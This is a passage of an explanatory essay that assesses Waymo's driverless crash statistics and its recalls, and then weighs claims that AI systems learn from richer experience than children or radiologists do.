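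Simulation is more useful for finding faults, because a single failure can reveal one. It can also test specific dangers without putting anyone at risk. In one study, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, all these crashes began with human mistakes, so the study could not reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

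### Waymo's crash record

Waymo also publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below were calculated from the company's percentages and differences. The 95% intervals were calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

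| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last interval is wide because it depends on only three crashes. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. If it were 0.62, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more. Dividing these limits by 58 gives a range of 1% to 15% of the human rate. Even the upper limit is far below the human rate, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

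The record is much less informative about deaths. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of zero would barely show that the cars match human drivers. Waymo includes deaths in the last row of the table rather than reporting them separately because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. They had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

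An injury crash from January 2026 shows why it is hard to judge fault from such counts. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a schoolgirl in Santa Monica got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Federal agencies are investigating the crash.

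### How fair the comparison is

Waymo chose the methods and did the calculations, but outsiders can check much of the work. The company uses crash reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and it offers its data for download. Its staff have also described the methods in peer-reviewed papers.

The human benchmark starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark varies greatly by location. For injury crashes, it is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

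People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark to compensate. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes for human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction relative to the benchmark would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, so underreporting probably makes its advantage there look smaller than it is.

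Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so the per-driver figure is the right comparison for its crash rate. Using the number of crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

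Other differences are harder to remove. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the comparison does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. The benchmark is not matched for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo's cars also travel empty between rides, when a crash cannot injure anyone inside them. The company replies that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much as injury crashes, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

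The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference, even though newer cars have better safety equipment. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison. According to NetChoice, a technology industry group, it found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The second figure is very close to Waymo's own. The study covered about 50 million Waymo miles, and The Drive considered the limitations of the data the study's most important lesson. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive.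 Waymo discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily, so even an independent study depends on the company for the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

The comparison also combines data from many versions of the software. A separate analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. The falling rate is encouraging, but a software update can improve most of a car's driving and still introduce a new fault.

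### Passing school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars began to break this rule in 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

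This was a failure of the driving system. Earlier versions had the same feature without this fault, so their good record around buses did not carry over to the new version. Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Violations continued. The Austin school district reported 19 violations in a letter quoted by Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Five happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the correction, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. The district had recorded 23 cases by late January, according to Education Week (2026).

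At least one of the later cases involved a human error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

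The driving system had stopped correctly, and the worker gave the wrong answer. But Waymo's procedures also contributed, because they allowed one wrong answer to set the car moving again. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The incident would count as a violation for all six vehicles, but since nobody crashed, none of them would appear in the crash comparison.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether Waymo's correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after the company said it had finished installing the correction. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the regulator still has to identify the causes. The same software fault could have persisted, a different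 one could have occurred, or remote workers could have made further mistakes.

We also can't tell from the share of incidents after the correction whether incidents became rarer. Suppose there were 10 violations in the eight weeks before the correction and 15 in the following 50 weeks. Most happened after the correction, but the weekly rate fell by 76%. Any violation after the correction still shows that the cars could pass a bus illegally, whatever the cause.

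Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. To apply the rule of three, we would need to know how many stopped school buses its cars had met in that time. If they had met 3,000 and stopped correctly for all of them, the upper bound on their violation rate would be one in 1,000 encounters. But the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not issue a citation for every violation.

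### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. It slowed down but did not stop, and the water swept it into a creek. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and that NHTSA described the recall in May.

This too was a failure of the driving system. The software could slow the car for standing water, but it had no adequate rule for when to stop. SFist, a San Francisco news site, suggests that Waymo may have overcorrected after earlier versions stopped in traffic for small puddles. To avoid entering deep water without obstructing traffic at every puddle, a car has to judge the water's depth from its surface.

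Waymo first responded, on the day of the incident, by tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps to keep cars away from roads likely to flood. Such restrictions can reduce the danger quickly by changing where the cars drive, but they don't improve the software's ability to judge water.

Two months earlier, Waymo's announcement of its World Model had included a simulated suburban street under floodwater, with furniture floating in it. The example shows that a developer can simulate a rare situation without having solved the problem of driving in it. It does not show whether the driving software had trained on flooded roads, or whether the simulated water behaved like the water in San Antonio.

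### The San Francisco blackout

In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals across parts of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. According to SFist, many cars sent requests at the same time for remote workers to confirm how to cross intersections without working signals, and the company said the requests had overwhelmed its staff. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a page on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that at least 63 cars needed manual retrieval and that the stalled cars delayed one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. These figures need confirmation from a better source.

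The main failure here was operational, because Waymo did not have enough staff to answer the requests. But the requests resulted from the design of the driving system, which made the cars depend on confirmation in a situation that could affect all of them at once.

An invented example shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars share 40 remote workers, each of whom can answer two requests a minute. If each car sends one request every half hour, the workers receive about 27 requests a minute and can answer up to 80. During a blackout, each car reaches a dead traffic light after every two minutes of driving and has to request help. The workers can still answer only 80 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every ten minutes, driving for two minutes and blocking an intersection for the other eight.

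Failures like this violate the assumption that trials are independent. A million miles of normal driving may include thousands of successful requests for help, but those requests don't test what happens when every car needs help in the same minute.

### Freeways and construction zones

Waymo's crash comparison does not cover freeways, where the company began carrying passengers in California in November 2025. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company stopped its freeway service in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, issued a recall in June and resumed service in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from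 state freeways*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the department's statement that the November incidents came after Waymo had acted to correct similar ones in May. Unlike the school-bus query, the ban was a regulator's judgment that the cars were dangerous, though the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

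### Low crash rates and rare failures

The last of Waymo's ten lessons is that "there is no substitute for actual fully autonomous miles", however many miles a company drives in simulation or with a person supervising. Waymo benefits from this argument because it has far more driverless miles than most of its rivals, but its recalls also support the argument. The company tests new software in simulation before release, but it found the school-bus fault by monitoring cars on the road.

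Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with serious failures in unusual situations, because those situations contribute so little to the average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 is unusual, and on those miles Waymo's cars have injury crashes at 100 times the average human rate. Human drivers average 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate on the unusual miles would be 377 per million. Those crashes would account for only 0.04 of Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 per million miles. Over 271 million miles, that is about ten of the 183 injury crashes, and Waymo's overall rate would still be 82% below the human average.

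Most of the failures described above would not affect that figure, because passing a bus, stalling at a dead signal or driving into a closed lane counts only if it leads to a crash. The average is a sensible guide for a passenger crossing Phoenix on an ordinary afternoon, but it is of little use to a road worker in a closed lane, where any car that arrives has already driven in by mistake.

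## Whether AI systems have richer experience than people

Waymo (2026) described its fleet's first 220 million driverless miles as "over 250 human lifetimes behind the wheel". Geoffrey Hinton made a similar comparison in a 2023 talk, reported by Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton said that a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice more trends than one who had seen a thousand, and that AI has the same advantage. In both comparisons, "experience" means data, which is the technical sense of the word.

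The argument is strongest for rare events. If a disease affects one person in a million, a doctor with 1,000 patients has a 0.1% chance of having seen a case, while the doctor with 100 million has seen about 100. Similarly, an event that most people encounter once in a lifetime of driving should appear in Waymo's logs about 250 times.

Both comparisons are incomplete. A doctor also learns from textbooks and journals, which summarise the patients of thousands of other doctors. Waymo's total is the distance its cars drove, which may be far more than they needed for learning. The richness of experience also depends on more than the amount of data, including how varied the data is, how much of it is new, whether the learner can act and see the result, and how many examples each skill takes.

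### Words heard and tokens read

Language models exceed people most in the amount of text they learn from. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on the household. Keen readers add about 10 million words a year. The table compares his totals with Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, or about 27 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token.

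| Person | Words so far | Qwen3's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 4.5 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 450,000 |
| Well-read 20-year-old who heard a lot of speech | 400 million | 68,000 |

Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude for the models of 2020 to 2022, and it has widened since then because training sets have grown. *Children are much better at learning language than AI* (2025) repeats the popular claim that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words. Hearing Qwen3's training set at the same speed would take more than two million years.

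These numbers show that the models have read more than people, but also that people need far less to learn. Even a child from the quietest household can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks a small child has taken in about as much data as an AI system, if we count what the child sees. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his estimate that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone.

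A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for about 58 million seconds by the age of four, so LeCun's estimate of 10^14 bytes implies about 1.7 million bytes per second. The two optic nerves have roughly a million fibres each, which makes the rate a little under one byte per fibre per second, and the total changes in proportion to that rate.

| Assumed rate per fibre | Both eyes, per second | Total by age four |
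|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 0.25 million bytes | 1.4 × 10^13 bytes |
| 1 byte per second | 2 million bytes | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes |
| 4 bytes per second | 8 million bytes | 4.6 × 10^14 bytes |

Counting only one eye, since both see almost the same scene, would halve each total.

The figure for text is uncertain too. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate for the indexed web was 510 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10^15 bytes, 20 times LeCun's figure. Qwen3's training set is about 1.4 × 10^14 bytes. So the child has probably seen about as many bytes as a large language model trains on, but fewer than the whole web contains.

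A raw count of bytes also ignores repetition. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives about 100 million bytes, nearly all of them predictable from the first second. If 99% of what a child sees is predictable from the moment before, only about 10^12 bytes are new. If a good model can predict text so well that each four-byte token contains only 4 bits of new information, 10^14 bytes of text contain about 1.3 × 10^13 new bytes, or 13 times as many as the child receives. If only 90% of what the child sees is predictable, the two amounts are nearly equal. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but argues that it contains a lot of information about how the world works, such as how objects fall, which children learn without labels.

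The number of bytes received is a poor guide to learning. A child born blind receives none of the 10^14 bytes of visual data in LeCun's estimate but still learns to talk and reason. People also store far less than they receive. According to The Swaddle's *Kids’ Brains Absorb 1.5 MB of Data*, Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, and his co-author estimated that mastering a native language requires storing about 1.5 megabytes of information.

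### Many patients or many hospitals

A language model's training text covers more languages, professions and periods of history than any person could encounter, but its only information about how a peach smells is what people have written. Whether the model or a person has more varied experience therefore depends on the task.

Sheer volume can also hide a lack of variety. Suppose we want to know the average result of a blood test across a country. People's results typically differ from one another by 20 units, and each hospital's equipment typically shifts all of its results by 5 units in one direction or the other. With H hospitals and n patients in total, spread evenly, the typical error of the average is

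√(5²/H + 20²/n)

The error is 1.6 units with 100 million patients at ten hospitals, but only 0.25 units with 10,000 patients at 1,000 hospitals. This is because adding patients at the same ten hospitals provides no information about how other hospitals differ.

Hinton's doctor would have this problem if the 100 million patients all came from a few large hospitals. Waymo's 250 lifetimes of driving have a similar limit because they took place in five metropolitan areas. A person with one lifetime of driving may have encountered fewer unusual events than Waymo's fleet but more kinds of roads and weather.

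### Acting and seeing the result

A doctor can change a patient's dose and see what happens, but a model that learns from medical records is limited to records of what other doctors did. More records do not always make up for being unable to try a change and observe the result.

Suppose a drug reduces deaths by a fifth. Among severely ill patients, 50% die without it and 40% with it, and among mildly ill patients the figures are 5% and 4%. The two groups are the same size, but doctors give the drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Across all the records, 36.4% of treated patients die, compared with 9.5% of untreated ones, so the drug looks deadly. If the records include how ill each patient was, a model can correct for this. If they don't, even 100 million records would give a precise but wrong answer. A trial that assigned the drug by coin toss would find death rates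 of about 22% with it and 27.5% without, and about 2,000 patients would usually be enough to detect the difference.

Richard Sutton objects more generally to calling text "experience". In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that experience is what happens to an agent when it acts. Text records what other people said and did, so a model that learns to predict it learns what a person would probably write next, but not what would happen if the model itself acted.

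Andrej Karpathy replied the following month in an essay called *Animals vs Ghosts*. He largely accepted Sutton's description of language models, but argued that animals don't learn everything from their own experience either. A zebra can run soon after birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error, because evolution prepared its brain. Karpathy considers pretraining a crude substitute for evolution because it gives a model a starting point from which it can learn by practice.

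Pretraining resembles evolution more in its role than in its contents. The human genome has about 3 billion letters with four possibilities each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, while a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes. Evolution can pass on a body, some ready-made behaviour and a brain that learns certain things easily, but nothing like a library. Pretraining gives a model a great many facts, but apparently much less ability to learn quickly.

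Sutton's objection also applies less to systems that practise. A model that writes programs and runs them against tests gets the results of its own actions, and so does a Waymo car when it brakes. Waymo's claim is therefore stronger than Hinton's on this point, although developers decide which results the next version of the software learns from.

### How many examples a skill takes

People seem to need far fewer examples to learn each new skill. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, points out that a student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. He estimates that teaching a model each skill also takes at least hundreds of human experts to write sample solutions, grading rules and explanations. Companies advertise this work for tasks as narrow as polishing Word documents.

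Patel doubts that models have become much more efficient learners in recent years, and attributes most of their progress to more and better data. One of his reasons is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by collecting a model's outputs, but they can't copy its unpublished training methods. If the methods mattered most, catching up should take longer. The argument is plausible but indirect, and rivals may also work out similar methods themselves.

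The results on ARC-AGI-3 complicate his view. With a harness that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra learned those unfamiliar games faster than people did, if we count only what it did after the game began. But it needed vastly more data if we include the training that made this possible. A fair comparison would then have to include a person's whole life before the game, and perhaps the evolution of the brain.

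Huge training sets also leave gaps in what models can do. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a set of 388 visual puzzles such as following a line through a tangle or counting stacked blocks. The best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. On a shorter version, most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. The same models scored above 90% on tests of expert knowledge, so training that gave them specialist knowledge had not taught them some visual skills that small children have. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

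### Models trained on a child's share of data

Researchers have tried several ways of training models on only as much data as a child gets. If the amount of data fully explained what models can do, these models should perform very poorly.

BabyLM is an annual competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, with a second track limited to 10 million. A child who hears a million words a month reaches 100 million at about the age of eight. In *BabyLM Turns 4*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced this year's round, which adds a multilingual track. The competition has shown that transformers can learn much of a language's grammar from this much text, but they have not gained a comparable understanding of the physical world, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*. Many entrants in the first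 round gave their models easy text before hard text, as parents and schools do with children, but mostly gained little.

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used speech that real children had heard. Twenty English-speaking families recorded their homes with cameras worn by children aged six months to three years. The researchers trained small language models on the transcripts, then asked them to choose the better of two sentences. These are the results for a model with 124 million parameters:

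| Test | One family's speech (average) | All 20 families' speech |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| Applying what is true of a category to a new member | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50.2% | 50.1% |

Guessing scores 50%, so the models learned some grammar and almost nothing else that these tests could detect. But the transcripts totalled only 2.8 million tokens, less than a talkative household produces in three months, and the models had no access to what the children saw while people were speaking. The results are therefore a poor test of what a model could learn from a full childhood.

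Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of simple dialogue between children and adults, written by GPT-4. As the amount of training text grew, results on meaning and world knowledge improved more with this dialogue than with the real speech. But some of that knowledge may have come from GPT-4 itself.

Other researchers have trained models on pictures as well as words. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes a model that Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by a boy called Sam. The recordings were made between the ages of six and 25 months and cover about 1% of his waking hours. The model learned to match still frames with the words people were saying at that moment. When it had to pick the picture of an object, such as a ball, from four frames,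 it was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also recognised many of the objects in new pictures.

Sam's model learned only tens of words, all nouns for visible things. It was very good at "sand" and "car" but did no better than chance on "hand" and "room", and its best words weren't the ones children usually learn first. It also received speech as written words, while a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound. To work on that problem, researchers at Princeton trained models on recordings from children's first 1,000 days. The models did poorly until the researchers had them replay short stretches of audio, but then learned to recognise thousands of words, according to Pplware's Portuguese report *Esta IA aprendeu milhares de palavras apenas a ouvir um bebé*.

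More video has not solved the problem so far. A 2026 challenge called EgoBabyVLM, from Meta, Stanford and other institutions, uses about 1,000 hours of video from cameras worn by babies and toddlers, which is still only about three months of a child's waking life. DonanımHaber reports that current types of model did worse than expected on this footage, which is messier than the selected pictures and captions they usually train on.

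### Why children need less

Frank gives three possible explanations, which could all be partly right.

Evolution may give children a head start, either as built-in knowledge of objects and people or as a brain that learns certain things easily. Sam's model shows that a learner can pick up some nouns without any machinery made specially for language, but its failure on a word as common as "hand" suggests that children don't learn that way.

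Another explanation is that children connect words with what they see, hear, touch and taste. This fits the finding that the child-scale models learn grammar better than world knowledge. Grammar can be learned from word order alone, but people seldom mention obvious facts, such as that a dropped cup falls. No single sense can be essential, though, because blind children and deaf children also learn language.

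The remaining explanation is that children learn from people who respond to them. Adults repeat words, simplify their sentences and talk about whatever the child is looking at. According to *Children are much better at learning language than AI*, the developmental psychologist Caroline Rowland and colleagues put more weight on what the child does. A child who crawls towards a toy, points at it and waits for someone to name it is helping to choose the next example. A language model in pretraining is given the next passage whether or not it could learn anything from it.

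Feng and colleagues looked for signs of this in their transcripts. The families whose speech produced better models differed from the others in the statistics of their vocabulary and in how they took turns speaking. This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared 175 features across only 25 training sets. Even if none mattered, we would expect about nine to pass the usual significance test by chance.

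Frank adds that part of the gap may come from unequal tests. Researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones. But this can't be the main reason, because adults pass most of the tests that models take, even though they have encountered only a tiny fraction of the text that models have.

### The radiology forecast: accuracy

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the same tasks better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). His reason was that a machine could have much broader experience than a doctor, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

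Ten years later, he looks right about some tasks. Knowable Magazine reports that AI tools now interpret certain images as well as trained radiologists do, and sometimes better. By early 2026, American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology.

But a radiologist can still help a program that has a higher average score. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives the hypothetical example of a program that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans when radiologists find 90%. Of 1,000 nodules, the program misses 50 and the radiologist 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have only five misses in common. Even if the radiologist caught only ten of the program's 50 misses, the pair would find more nodules than the program alone.

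False alarms are another reason to keep a person involved. Suppose 50 of 10,000 people have a disease, and a program correctly classifies 95% of those who have it and 95% of those who don't. It raises about 48 correct alarms and 498 false ones, so someone has to sort the correct alarms from the false ones.

A radiologist and an AI program do better together only if the radiologist knows when to overrule the program. In a study described in Knowable Magazine, even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI had given them a wrong prediction. People can also become less careful when they work with a program that is nearly always right.

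Accuracy at one hospital may not carry over to the next either, as happened with the COVID-19 networks that had learned hospital markings. A radiologist who changes jobs can usually ignore a new style of lettering in the corner of an X-ray. Those networks were research models from 2020, so we can't judge from them how well today's products work at new hospitals, but a fair comparison with radiologists still needs images from hospitals that supplied no training data.

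### The radiology forecast: jobs

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong for the United States. The number of active radiologists there has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. The Decoder reports that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models in its radiology department, has grown from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400.

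Several things kept demand for radiologists high. Americans are getting older, more of them have insurance, and cheaper, faster scans have led doctors to order more. Public insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Suppose reading takes up 40% of their time, AI halves the time each reading takes, and every kind of work grows by 25%. The total time needed is then 1.25 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.0 times what it was, so the number of radiologists employed stays the same.

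The outcome was different at iKang, a Chinese company that provides health checks, mostly for employers. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, report that the company cut its radiologists from about 400 to 160 while still reading up to 8 million images a year. AI marks suspicious areas on each scan, then a radiologist reads the whole scan and decides. The company estimates that this halved the reading time.

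Halving the time alone would have reduced the number of radiologists needed only to about 200. The rest of the cut probably came from reorganisation. Each branch used to have two or three radiologists, however busy it was. Most scans now go to 16 regional centres, and the company pays bonuses for extra reading. Radiologists at iKang also did little besides read scans, and the number of scans did not grow, so they had little other work to fill the time saved.

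The company also claims that the AI is about as accurate as its most senior radiologists, that combining the two reduced errors, and that the gap in quality between smaller and large cities narrowed. This would be useful evidence that the system works in many places, but it comes from the company itself, and Gong and colleagues give no error rates.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He still thinks he was right about the direction of change, though wrong about its speed, and now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate. Read this way, his forecast about accuracy has held up fairly well for particular tasks, but a forecast about image analysis did not justify advice about a whole profession.

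The radiologists who kept their jobs at iKang were generally the more experienced ones, and the new system relies on their judgement. They gained that experience partly by reading the routine scans that AI now reads first, so the company will eventually need another way to train their successors.
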